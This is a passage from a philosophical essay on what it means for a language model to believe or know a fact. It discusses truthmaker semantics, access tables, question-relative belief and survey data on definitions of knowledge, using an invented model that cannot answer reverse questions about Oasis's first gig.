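Suppose you know that you locked the front door. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, but you probably don't know that, since a report of an open door might well make you reconsider. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who uses this example, thinks the reason is that the conclusion changes the subject from the door to evidence about the door.

Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, turns this idea into a definition, using a theory by the philosopher Kit Fine. The theory replaces whole worlds with states, which are pieces of a world that can be parts of larger pieces. A proposition is the set of states that make it true, and it includes only states that are wholly relevant to its truth. The state *o*, in which Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk, makes the Oasis proposition true. The state *r*, in which it rains in Manchester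 on the same day, does not. Let *B* be the set of states that represents everything someone believes. They believe a proposition *p* if two conditions hold:

- every state in *p* is part of some state in *B*
- every state in *B* has some part that is in *p*

Suppose a model believes only that Oasis started at the Boardwalk, so that *B* = {*o*}. The states that make "Oasis started at the Boardwalk or it rained" true are *o*, *r* and the two together. But *r* is not part of *o*, so the first condition fails and the model doesn't believe the "or" sentence. It believes only the proposition about Oasis, whereas in the earlier example with four worlds, a model with the same information automatically knew the "or" proposition and two others as well.

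Jago defends the result with an example from Stalnaker. In 1700 William III of England believed that war with France could be avoided, but it would be odd to say he believed that nuclear war could be avoided, since he had no concept of nuclear war.

Fine's theory can also separate the Riemann hypothesis from "2 + 2 = 4" if different states make them true. Fine takes states as basic instead of constructing them from possible worlds, so he can allow as many as he needs, though it isn't obvious what a state of the numbers would be. Yablo constructs states from possible worlds, and Jago notes that this prevents his theory from drawing some distinctions.

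The two Oasis sentences most naturally count as expressing one proposition, because a single event made both true. Yablo's notion of subject matter offers a way to reintroduce the two questions. He treats "there are nine stars" as about how many stars there are, so a subject matter is something like a question. "Where did Oasis start?" and "Which famous band started at the Boardwalk?" would then be different subjects, though the same state answers both.

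### One relation or two

Structured propositions leave a question open. *D* is the relation of a band to the place where it played its first gig. Its converse, *D\**, is the relation of such a place to the band. The direct sentence could express the list given above, and the reverse sentence could express

*⟨⟨the Boardwalk, Oasis⟩, D\*⟩*

If *D* and *D\** are different relations, these lists have different parts, which looks like a reason to count two propositions.

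"Is above" and "is below" seem to differ in meaning, which suggests that they are two relations, each the converse of the other. But if an airplane flies over a bird, there seems to be only one fact, whether we say that the airplane is above the bird or that the bird is below the airplane. According to Orilia (2022), Bertrand Russell gave more weight to the meanings in 1903 and accepted converse relations, but by 1913 he gave more weight to the fact and rejected them.

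Accepting both relations doesn't commit anyone to two propositions. In *How to Be a Postmodal Directionalist*, Dixon sets out a dilemma that Fine posed for people who think a relation such as loving differs from its converse. They have to give up either the principle that no fact or proposition comes from more than one relation, or the principle that Dante's loving Bice is the same thing as Bice's being loved by Dante. Someone who gives up the first can say that *D* and *D\** are different relations that produce the same proposition. Getting two propositions about Oasis requires giving up the second, but then it seems that two facts came about at the Boardwalk on 14 August 1991, one with the band first and one with the club first, which is hard to believe.

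In an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the philosopher Andrew Bacon pictures a relation as a box with two holes. Putting Oasis in the left hole gives "Oasis played their first gig at __". Putting the Boardwalk in the right hole gives "__ played their first gig at the Boardwalk". These half-filled boxes are different, but filling the remaining hole gives the same proposition either way. The direct question is like one half-filled box and the reverse question is like the other, so the questions can differ even though they are about the same fact.

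Not everyone would accept this. In 2007 the philosopher Jeffrey King held that any difference in grammatical structure between two sentences means they express different propositions, so the direct and reverse sentences would express two. But by 2018 he had a version of his view that allows sentences with quite different structures to express the same proposition, even across languages. A single Oasis proposition seems to fit most intuitions about the event itself better. The main reason to posit two is that they would explain the model's behaviour, but Bacon's boxes example shows that the difference could lie in the questions instead.

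### When every wording is a new fact

Some accounts divide propositions much further. The philosopher Peter Hanks identifies a proposition with a type of act, such as referring to Hillary Clinton and describing her as eloquent. Doing this with the name "Clinton" is one type, doing it with the name while thinking of her as a former first lady is another, and doing it while drawing a round square is a third. Hanks also has a broad type that covers referring to her in any way. Without that type, it would be hard to say that two people who think of her differently share a belief.

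Tests of language models also need something that stays the same across wordings. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, took Frege's senses as the inspiration for such a test. They gave GPT-3.5 a question, had the same model translate or paraphrase it, and then asked the new version. For *n* questions, the consistency score is

*C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ\*)*

where *rᵢ* is the reply to the original question, *rᵢ\** is the reply to the new version, and *f* is 1 if the replies agree and 0 if they don't. The score doesn't depend on whether the replies are correct. In one of their illustrations the model gives the capital of Morocco as "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The answer should be Rabat, but the replies are consistent.

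The experiments covered five languages, and the questions ranged from simple facts to four standard tests of language understanding. Ohmer and colleagues found many inconsistencies, even on simple facts, and their follow-up analyses suggested that the model's grasp of a task depended on how the task was worded. The model was a version from June 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent a model released in late 2026 would be. The design is still useful because the model writes the second version itself, so its inconsistencies can't easily be attributed to someone else's translation changing the meaning.

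If every wording expresses a different proposition, a model that answers "Rabat" in English and "Marrakesch" in German knows one fact and is ignorant of another. It hasn't contradicted itself, because it hasn't accepted and rejected the same proposition. The function *f* also becomes hard to justify, since it counts "yes" and "ja" as agreeing only because they answer the same question.

Someone who favors very fine propositions could reply that the two answers are still inconsistent because they can't both be true. That's fair, but it compares the answers by the worlds in which they are true, which is the coarse standard that fine propositions were supposed to replace. By that standard, a mathematician who accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 and doubts the Riemann hypothesis is also inconsistent. So the evaluator still needs a way of grouping propositions that is finer than sets of worlds and coarser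 than sentences.

Some evidence suggests that models store different wordings separately. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited the weights of GPT-J, an older language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers concludes that the editing method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition. This more modest conclusion seems better than positing a separate fact for each direction and each language, because then any failure to generalise could be redescribed as perfect knowledge of a smaller fact.

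Ordinary talk about belief also ignores many differences in wording. In Jago's example, Anna describes her eye trouble to Cath, whom she thinks of as the doctor at the hospital who knows about eyes. We can sensibly say that Anna believes Cath is an ophthalmologist, "although she wouldn't put it like that".

Probably no single level of detail is right for every purpose. Suppose we count two sentences as expressing the same proposition whenever anyone who understands them can see at once that they are equivalent. Then "2x + 6 = 10" and "2x = 4" express the same proposition, and so do "2x = 4" and "x = 2", so all three express the same proposition. The same reasoning applies to a chain of a thousand lines, even if nobody could see that the first line is equivalent to the last. To avoid this, we would have to say that some obvious step changes the proposition, which is too fine. Bjerring and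 Schwarz conclude more generally that any notion of content must be implausibly coarse, implausibly fine, or both.

An evaluator testing knowledge of bands and clubs can reasonably count propositions by the things and relations they involve, ignoring language and word order. This fits well with Calderon and colleagues' definition of a fact as a proposition about two entities. Counting this way may give odd results for long chains of algebra, but those rarely come up in questions about bands or clubs.

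### Recognising a sentence without being able to find it

Suppose an evaluator gives the invented model the sentence "The famous band that played their first gig at the Boardwalk club was Oasis" and asks whether it is true. The model answers "yes" every time, and it answers "no" when the sentence names The Stone Roses instead. But when asked which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, it still answers "The Stone Roses".

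Even if every sentence expresses its own proposition, there is only one proposition here, because the correct answer to the reverse question, written out in full, is word for word the sentence that the model accepted. The objects, the relation, the senses and the order are all the same. By the principle about accepting sentences, the model believes what the sentence expresses, but it still can't produce the name when asked the reverse question.

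People have the same trouble in chess, like Schwarz's player who missed the checkmate. Jago has a more extreme case, a game with no clock in which a draw counts as a win for black, so somebody has to win. At every stage, one player has a strategy that guarantees a win, but nobody has ever calculated it except in certain endgames. Jago writes that he makes a "daft move" because he can only follow so many possible replies before his mind wanders, not because he is missing a concept or because his beliefs about the game are in separate fragments. He accepts that his own account of belief doesn't capture this limit.

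A player may also fail to find a winning move but recognise it immediately when someone points it out. The position, the move and the sentence that describes it are the same in both cases, and only the player's task differs. That is a reason not to say that the player knew one proposition when shown the move and lacked another when searching for it.

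## Knowledge available under some questions and not others

A description of what someone knows could mention the task as well as the proposition. The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) develop such an account in *Fragmentation and information access*, starting with the example of the reverse phone book, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. It has the same listings as an ordinary phone book but sorts them by number. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of whoever answered a particular number could look up the person's name and use it to gain their trust. The two books differ only in what information a reader can get from them immediately. Elga and Rayo call such information "accessible".

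Human memory often works like this too. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he insists that he knows but can't come up with the name. He could therefore deliver a letter addressed to her, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

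Elga and Rayo also discuss the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". Many people struggle to find the answer, "dreamt", although they have been able to spell it for years. They even knew that it ended in "mt", since if someone had told them so beforehand, they could have replied that they already knew. It is odd that the puzzle wasn't trivial, given that they had all the information they needed. On Elga and Rayo's account, the information was accessible for some purposes, such as writing "dreamt" in a letter, but not for finding a word from its last two letters. Solving the puzzle makes it accessible for that purpose too. Some philosophers would say that the solver also learns something new, but Elga and Rayo doubt it.

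### Access tables

Elga and Rayo record these differences in an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a situation where someone has to choose what to do or say, with the information they can use in that situation. The information may be false. If we assume that the invented model's wrong answer to the reverse question is always The Stone Roses, its table might begin like this:

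| Elicitation condition | Accessible information |
|---|---|
| Gets the band, has to give the venue | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| Gets the venue, has to give the band | The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk |
| Gets the full sentence about Oasis, has to say whether it is true | Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk |

Jack's table would have nothing relevant in the row for apartment numbers, because he can't think of any name, rather than naming the wrong neighbour. The last row covers a model that recognises a sentence it can't complete. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* gives a human example. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks whether it was Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course."

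Given a person's desires, the table predicts that they will act in whatever way would satisfy those desires if the information for their present condition were true. Jack always wants to be helpful, but he can only help people who already have the name.

The right-hand column can use either coarse-grained or fine-grained propositions. Elga and Rayo prefer sets of possible worlds, with degrees of confidence attached. Leaving those degrees aside, we can write *K_c* for the information state under condition *c*. A proposition *p* is then accessible under *c* if

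*K_c ⊆ p*

In the earlier example with four worlds, we had to choose one set for the invented model, either {1, 2}, where Oasis started at the Boardwalk, or {1, 2, 3, 4}, which left open where they started. An access table lets us assign {1, 2} to the direct question and {1, 2, 3, 4} to the reverse one. The false information about The Stone Roses doesn't settle where Oasis started. There is still only one Boardwalk proposition, and the model has access to it only under the direct question.

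Conditions can also differ in how someone has to answer. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who couldn't say at what angle a slot was tilted, or hold up a card at the same angle. But when she had to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached out. Cyclists sometimes even have contrary information for different purposes. To turn right, all competent cyclists typically start by steering left, but most would say they start by steering right if they had to explain it.

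An access table implies nothing about how a mind stores information. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with customers who only want a book delivered fast and don't care whether the seller keeps it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. Similarly, two drinkers in a bar full of alien species could have the same information under the same condition, even if their brains worked quite differently. This makes access tables convenient for comparing people with language models, since Jack and a model could have the same row even if different mechanisms produced it.

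### Why not just say what Jack believes?

Elga and Rayo think that we can't avoid mentioning conditions somewhere, a practice they call indexing. Suppose that people who believe something can fill in any blank in a sentence that expresses it. Jack takes two exams, with one question each:

- The person in apartment __ is named Beatrice Ogden.
- The person in apartment 23-H is named __.

He passes the exam that asks for the apartment and fails the one that asks for the name. We can't predict these results by saying either that he believes the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden or that he doesn't, because he should pass both exams if he believes it and fail both if he doesn't.

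We could say that Jack believes it with respect to one exam but not the other. This works, but it is a form of indexing.

Alternatively, Jack's beliefs might be unstable, so that he has no belief about 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, and then he quickly acquires one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack's mind beforehand made this so easy. Answering "nothing" leaves his memories out of the description of his mind. If he had a memory that became a belief when he recalled it, we still need to say which memories he can recall under which conditions, so we are indexing his memories instead of his beliefs.

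They make the same point about guises, arguing that a proposition under a guise can be seen as a pair of the proposition and a condition for accessing it. This attaches the condition to what Jack believes instead of to his believing it, but they don't think the difference matters.

I think they are right, as long as guises can be more than ways of wording a proposition. The invented model accepts the full answer to the reverse question but can't complete it. If a guise is just the way a sentence presents a proposition, the model has the right guise and still fails. Guises can replace an access table only if recognising a sentence and completing it involve different guises, and in that case "guise" means nearly the same thing as "condition".

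One might also say that Jack lacks the belief that "Beatrice Ogden" is the correct way to fill in the blank on the exam. Elga and Rayo reply that this belief picks out a condition too, since it mentions a particular question. Jack may also have had the belief all along, since if he is like Lucille, he would agree at once to "Beatrice Ogden" as the correct answer if someone suggested it.

### Whether one condition is enough

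An access table alone doesn't determine what someone believes or knows. The simplest rule is that access under any one condition is enough. In 1996, David Lewis tentatively accepted this rule for knowledge, suggesting that a person knows something if any one of the "compartments" of their mind knows it. Early evaluators followed much the same rule. The rule is also premise 3 of the argument that made knowledge too easy, which implied that a model knows a fact even if it can state it only in pig Latin after a recipe for leek soup.

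In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo find the corresponding rule for belief tempting but reject it, partly because of a version of the "dreamt" puzzle. Someone is stuck on a crossword clue that gives only the last two letters, M and T. When "dreamt" is on their mind, they are highly confident that it is an English word with that spelling. In the row for working on the clue without thinking of "dreamt", Elga and Rayo give this proposition a low probability, and so its negation a high one. If one row were enough for confidence, this person would be confident of both the proposition and its negation. Requiring every row to agree would be no better, because it would imply that the person is not confident about the spelling of "dreamt", when they clearly are.

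The low probability is questionable, because someone stuck on a crossword seems to have overlooked the word rather than to doubt its spelling. If that row were neutral, the contradiction would disappear. But contradictions also arise in cases that don't depend on this choice. Under the one-condition rule, a model that answers "Berlin" to one question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to another would believe both that the capital is Berlin and that it is Hamburg.

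This argument doesn't refute Lewis's rule for knowledge, because nobody can know something false. A model that answers both "Berlin" and "Hamburg" would know at most that the capital is Berlin, so the rule never implies that anyone knows a contradiction. The rule may still count too much as knowledge, as the leek soup case suggests.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, offers another case against the rule for belief. Someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. The listener briefly acts as if the tooth were gold, and the rule counts this as belief because it requires acting that way under only one condition. Language models often do the same. A model asked to write a short story in which Oasis start at the Haçienda will write as though they had, but it would be a mistake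 to credit it with that belief.

Elga and Rayo use a heuristic to connect access tables to beliefs, since they don't think any simple rule does so. It is based on the work of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who associates each belief with the behaviour people ordinarily expect of someone who has it. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so in the right circumstances, look there if they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised to find none. Under this heuristic, it is appropriate to say that someone has the belief if their access table predicts enough of this behaviour.

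A fan who believes that Oasis started at the Boardwalk will name the club if asked about the band's first gig, agree if someone says the band started there, and object if someone says it was the Haçienda. They will probably also mention Oasis if asked which famous band started at the Boardwalk. The invented model does most of these things. The model that needs pig Latin and leek soup does almost none of them, so it doesn't have the belief, which seems right.

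Elga and Rayo don't say how much is enough, though. Most people would probably still say Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. The case for belief is slightly weaker for the invented model, because Jack at least realises he has forgotten something, while the model confidently names another band. I would still say it has the belief, but someone who cared mostly about reverse questions could reasonably disagree.

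### Two witnesses

The table can contain more information than a description of what someone believes. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups. When she works with a police sketch artist, she just as confidently describes a fat face with no beard. A second witness does the reverse, picking out beardless men and describing bearded ones.

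The two witnesses' access tables contain the same two pieces of information, that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't, but attach them to opposite conditions. We can therefore use the tables to predict what each witness will do. Saying that the first witness believes both things wouldn't distinguish the two, because it is equally true of the second, who behaves differently in both situations. It would also be wrong to call either witness uncertain, since neither hesitates.

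Egan makes the same point about Lewis's beliefs about Princeton. Lewis uses one mental map on the train and another on Nassau Street. If we only list the two maps, we can't distinguish him from someone who uses them the other way round. Egan adds that a person can use two such sets of beliefs at once. For example, Ron plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

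Language models can differ in the same way. Suppose one model can name the venue where a band started but can't name the band when given the venue, and another can do only the reverse. "Knows it under some conditions" is true of both, but someone writing a guide to the bands that started at each of Manchester's old clubs should use the second model.

### How finely to divide the conditions

A table can fit any behaviour if its conditions are narrow enough. A table with one row for each kind of question correctly predicts 37 of the invented model's 40 replies, 19 of them "the Boardwalk" and 18 "The Stone Roses". A table with 40 rows, one for each attempt, would match every reply but couldn't predict the next one.

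In *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, Egan (2021) points out that some pairing of conditions and information will always fit what a person does. Elga and Rayo know about this problem. They want the conditions to be narrow enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough for the table to describe that behaviour systematically. They leave open whether each person has one correct table or just more and less useful ones.

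More fundamentally, Norby argues that philosophers who divide minds into fragments are left with a trivial law about belief and action. The law is that if you believe *p*, you will act as if *p* were true when the fragment that contains *p* is active. But the only available account of a fragment being active is that it is guiding behaviour. The law then amounts to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if *p* were true, you are disposed to act as if *p* were true.

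To make the law informative, we would have to find out when people use their beliefs. Psychologists have found, for example, that people retrieve a memory more easily if they have used it recently or often, or if something in their surroundings reminds them of it. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". But Norby thinks that once we have findings like these, they explain the behaviour and we no longer need the fragments.

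The fragments also don't correspond to known divisions of memory. Psychologists have evidence that people store facts about animals separately from facts about tools. But a picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses and none about spiders, so the fragments would have to divide the system that stores facts about animals.

I think Norby is right that saying "the fact was in another fragment" adds nothing to saying that Jack couldn't recall it. But access tables can be useful without that explanation, because an evaluator can test whether their conditions generalise. If a model fails reverse questions about Oasis, we can predict that it will also fail them about other bands and clubs, and then check. That prediction could be false, so it isn't trivial. It comes from choosing "reverse question" as a condition, though, and Norby could fairly say that the word "fragment" contributed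 nothing to it.

### Belief relative to questions

Another way to stop conditions from multiplying is to build them into the belief. Robert Stalnaker considered in 1991 whether beliefs might be tied to questions, but he wanted a theory of how belief guides action in general, "not just for expert systems and people who staff information booths". The philosopher Seth Yalcin later revived the idea, comparing a person's beliefs to an atlas of maps instead of a single map. (A language model is closer to an information booth than most believers are, so Stalnaker's worry is less pressing here.)

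In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) answers Stalnaker with a general theory on which a belief is an answer to a particular question, and people act on it whenever they face that question. Hoek objects that Elga and Rayo specify their conditions separately from what the person believes. When someone calmly sips their tea, we can safely conclude that they don't believe it is poisoned. We could rarely draw such conclusions if beliefs guided behaviour only when some separate condition happened to be met.

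Formally, a question sorts the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" puts the Boardwalk worlds in one group, the Haçienda worlds in another, and so on. "Which famous bands played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" sorts the same worlds into those where only Oasis did, those where only The Stone Roses did, those where both did, and so on. The content of a belief is a pair

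*⟨Q, A⟩*

where *Q* is a question and *A* is the set of groups that the answer leaves open. For the direct question, *A* contains just the Boardwalk group. For the reverse question, *A* contains every group in which Oasis are among the bands. Both answers are true in exactly the same worlds, but the questions differ, so the pairs do too, and a model can believe one without the other.

The situation determines which question someone faces. A choice raises a question if a complete answer to it would settle how every option would turn out. When Hoek's character Tom writes the word "dreamt" in a letter, he is choosing between spellings, and which ones succeed depends on how people spell that word. If a sphinx offers to make him rich for naming a word that ends in "mt", he has to choose between words, so he needs to know which words end that way. Because the two situations raise different questions,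 Tom can write the letter but can't answer the sphinx.

Hoek's theory also fits the case where the model recognises a sentence it can't complete. Hoek holds that people who believe something also believe every part of it, where a part draws no distinctions between worlds and rules out no possibilities beyond those the whole belief does. "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk?" only separates worlds where they played it there from worlds where they didn't, so its answer is part of the answer to the direct question. A model that knows the venue should therefore say "yes", but it may still be unable to answer the reverse question. An access table can record this pattern, but we could have predicted it from Hoek's theory.

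The theory does less well when the question stays the same but the model's answer changes, as when a long chat about the Haçienda makes a model get the direct question wrong. Hoek would have to say that the chat changed the model's beliefs, while an access table can list the question with and without the chat in separate rows. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue that theories of this kind avoid some problems of logical omniscience but run into similar ones. *Idle Questions* (2024) adds that Hoek's link between belief and action is too rigid, and I think the Haçienda chat is a good example of that rigidity.

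### Divided storage or limited processing

Elga and Rayo's tables also have trouble with long chains of reasoning, because Bjerring and Tang's objection to Stalnaker applies to each row. If a logic student's row contains the facts that formula *s₁* entails *s₂* and that *s₂* entails *s₃*, it also contains the fact that *s₁* entails *s₃*, which the student may not be able to see.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine that behaves more like the student. It takes two formulas and repeatedly applies a rule of inference, starting from the first, for a limited time. If it reaches the second formula in time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it just stops. The machine gets from *s₁* to *s₂* and from *s₂* to *s₃*, but runs out of time going from *s₁* to *s₃*. It doesn't need to be divided to fail this way, because it uses the same rule throughout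 and only lacks time.

According to the article, a system has access to information *i* in condition *c*, for the purpose of producing behaviour *b*, if it is disposed to make *b* depend on *i* in *c*. This definition still indexes access to conditions, but it drops the idea that each condition comes with a complete and coherent picture of the world. The disagreement with Elga and Rayo is over that idea, since they never claimed that the rows of a table were separate stores in the brain.

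The problem also arises outside logic, as Lewis's case shows. Suppose he has a fragment in which Nassau Street runs east–west and is parallel to the railway. That fragment also contains the consequence that the railway doesn't run north–south. So there should be some situation in which Lewis acts on this, for example by refusing to walk north or south along the tracks. But perhaps he never would, because he has never put the two beliefs together.

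A system can also contain information that is not accessible under any condition. Once Stalnaker's machine for odd and even numbers has its third component, that component controls everything the machine does. It gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones, so the machine can never report whether the first number was even. One part of the machine still registers that information, but no row of an access table would contain it. The article takes this as proof that limited access need not involve fragments, since a fragment is supposed to guide behaviour in at least some situations.

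Limited processing is the better explanation for logic problems because it accounts for why short proofs are easier than long ones, while an access table doesn't take length into account. Its advantage is smaller in the Oasis case because the reverse question doesn't need a long chain of steps. The invented model may therefore be more like Stalnaker's original machine, which had no component for comparing the two numbers, than like the one that ran out of time. More time would help only the latter. We would have to study how a real system works to know which machine it resembles, and the article doesn't do this for people or for language models. It also acknowledges that it has no general principle for getting from access to belief.

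Length also causes trouble for the table describing Schwarz's chess player, who failed when a problem required combining too many facts. We could add a row for problems that need two facts, another for three, and so on, but the table would then be little more than a record of the player's results. Schwarz thinks the general problem is to retrieve information in the form a task requires from a memory that holds it in many forms. This can go wrong because the conversion is too hard, or because part of the memory is "poorly indexed", which makes the information hard to find. He would like a model of this that doesn't depend on the details of a particular brain, but he isn't sure one exists, because the failures may follow no simple pattern when those details are left out.

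The Oasis case involves only one fact, so the model has nothing to combine. Its failure is better described as poor indexing. An ordinary phone book is badly indexed for the hacker, and nobody would try to explain this by dividing the book into fragments.

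## What knowledge requires beyond a correct answer

An access table doesn't show whether having the information it lists amounts to knowledge. Sometimes a right answer is all we mean by "know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the example of asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We count those who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The invented model knows where Oasis played their first gig in this lightweight sense, at least when asked directly.

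Most philosophers think "know" also has a stronger sense. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, he didn't know it would. A model could similarly be right about a Manchester band by naming a club that comes up a lot in its training data.

### Five definitions, applied to Oasis

Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. They illustrate some of the differences between them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and the fact that platypuses are mammals. By their definition, a model believes a proposition if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives.

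Crispin Sartwell held in 1992 that knowledge is just true belief. He could do without justification because he was strict about belief: a guess doesn't count as one, and "no belief stands in isolation". Fierro and colleagues turn this into a stronger notion, belief⁺. A model believes⁺ *p* if

- it believes *p*
- it believes every proposition that follows from *p*
- it believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

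To test this, an evaluator asks about *p* and then about its consequences. Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, those two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by this definition Llama-3 didn't know that they are. Whether the Oasis model passes depends on the form of the question. It answers "yes" when asked whether the famous band that started at the Boardwalk was Oasis, which is a yes-or-no question like those in the platypus test. But if it has to name the band, it ranks The Stone Roses above Oasis and fails.

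The traditional definition, justified true belief, is more forgiving. Fierro and colleagues attribute it to Robert Nozick, although he is better known for a different condition, that someone who knows *p* would not have believed it if it were false. Their version for models requires some rationale for the belief. An evaluator can look for a training text that plainly states *p*, or check the model's reasoning. Llama-3 passed by explaining step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. A single gig offers little to reason from, so the Oasis model would probably need the training text. If an evaluator found one, the model would know where Oasis started, despite its trouble with the reverse question. However, the model can't look up its own training data. Philosophers who think justification depends only on what is inside the knower would therefore say that the evaluator has a justification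 and the model doesn't.

Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and explains belief as an attempt at knowledge, rather than defining knowledge in terms of belief. Fierro and colleagues translate this as having *p* in a "knowledge bank", but nobody has found such a bank in a language model. On the most extreme reading, the whole model is the bank, so it knows whatever it outputs. The Oasis model would then know that The Stone Roses started at the Boardwalk, which is false. Williamson, like nearly everyone else, holds that nobody can know a falsehood, so this reading is a poor version of his view. Fierro and colleagues offer no test for the knowledge-bank definition and recommend using others.

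Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that comes from intellectual virtue, roughly meaning that the believer aims at the truth and reaches it for that reason. To count as knowledge, a model's belief would have to be "motivated only by truthfulness". How to test that is an open question, but we can at least try to exclude guesses. Fierro and colleagues describe work that discards any fact a model gets right even without the critical parts of the question. For example, we could remove the band's name from a question about Oasis and ask, "Where did the band play their first gig?" If the model still answered "the Boardwalk", its correct answer about Oasis would look like a guess about bands in general.

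J. L. Austin connected knowing with being able to make correct and relevant assertions. His account, adapted to language models, is like belief⁺ but covers only relevant consequences and tolerates some failures. Llama-3 does know that platypuses are mammals by this standard, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. The Oasis model meets the standard if it is used in an app about band histories, where the reverse question hardly matters, but not if it is used to write a guide to Manchester's clubs.

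### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. Respondents rated a statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In this table, "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2, and "agreed" means 4 or 5.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
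|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The philosophers' favourite definition was intellectual virtue, which is the one evaluators know least about how to test. Existing tests mostly rely, loosely, on true belief or correct predictions, and more philosophers rejected those definitions. But the survey didn't mention belief⁺ or consequences, so the computer scientists who agreed that knowledge is true belief had not agreed to the strict version. The groups were also small, with only about 38 computer scientists, so a difference of ten percentage points among them is about four people.

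Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models have knowledge now and 54% said they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said they do and 31% said they don't. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The survey is from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the answers about "now" are out of date, though the answers about what is possible in theory should be less so.

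### Requiring every consequence

The second condition of belief⁺ is closure. In the possible-worlds model, anyone who knew *p* automatically got credit for every *q* that follows from it, so even a thermostat got credit for knowing the Riemann hypothesis. Fierro and colleagues use the same principle to withdraw credit for *p* when a language model gets *q* wrong, which leaves the model with credit for almost nothing.

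Suppose a model must get every consequence of a fact right to count as knowing it. If it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 1,000 consequences right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 consequences, it is about 1 in 22,000. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing a large enough sample, but a larger sample makes the evaluator more likely to find a mistake that disqualifies the model.

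Mathematics makes the problem worse, because in the standard sense of "follows", every necessary truth follows from every proposition. To know where Oasis started, a model would need high confidence in every mathematical truth, including the Riemann hypothesis if it is true. The third condition is just as demanding. If we take a model's answer of 54 for 7 × 8 at face value, the model believes something impossible. An impossible proposition implies every other, including that Oasis started at the Haçienda, so this one mistake would mean that the model knows nothing.

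Sartwell wrote that he couldn't believe Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, and "fail to have any related beliefs". That requires only some related beliefs, which is much easier than having all the ones that follow. The platypus example is also weaker than it looks, since a zoologist might well say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and still know what a platypus is.

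Austin's definition avoids most of these problems by counting only relevant consequences. Another option is to give partial credit. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief holds up next to the other things a model doesn't reject. The stability of a belief *P* is

*γ(P) = (number of claims x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x)*

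where *x* ranges over the other claims that the model believes or has no view on, *Pr(P | x)* is its confidence in *P* given *x*, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If a model accepts that Oslo is in Norway but finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Norway may be fragile, even if the model looks as confident of it as it is that Paris is in France. One conflict lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

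Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models. Average stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. They also compared beliefs that the models held equally strongly, and challenged those beliefs repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. An evaluator can therefore use consequences and conflicts to help judge how far to rely on a belief, without requiring perfection.

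### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

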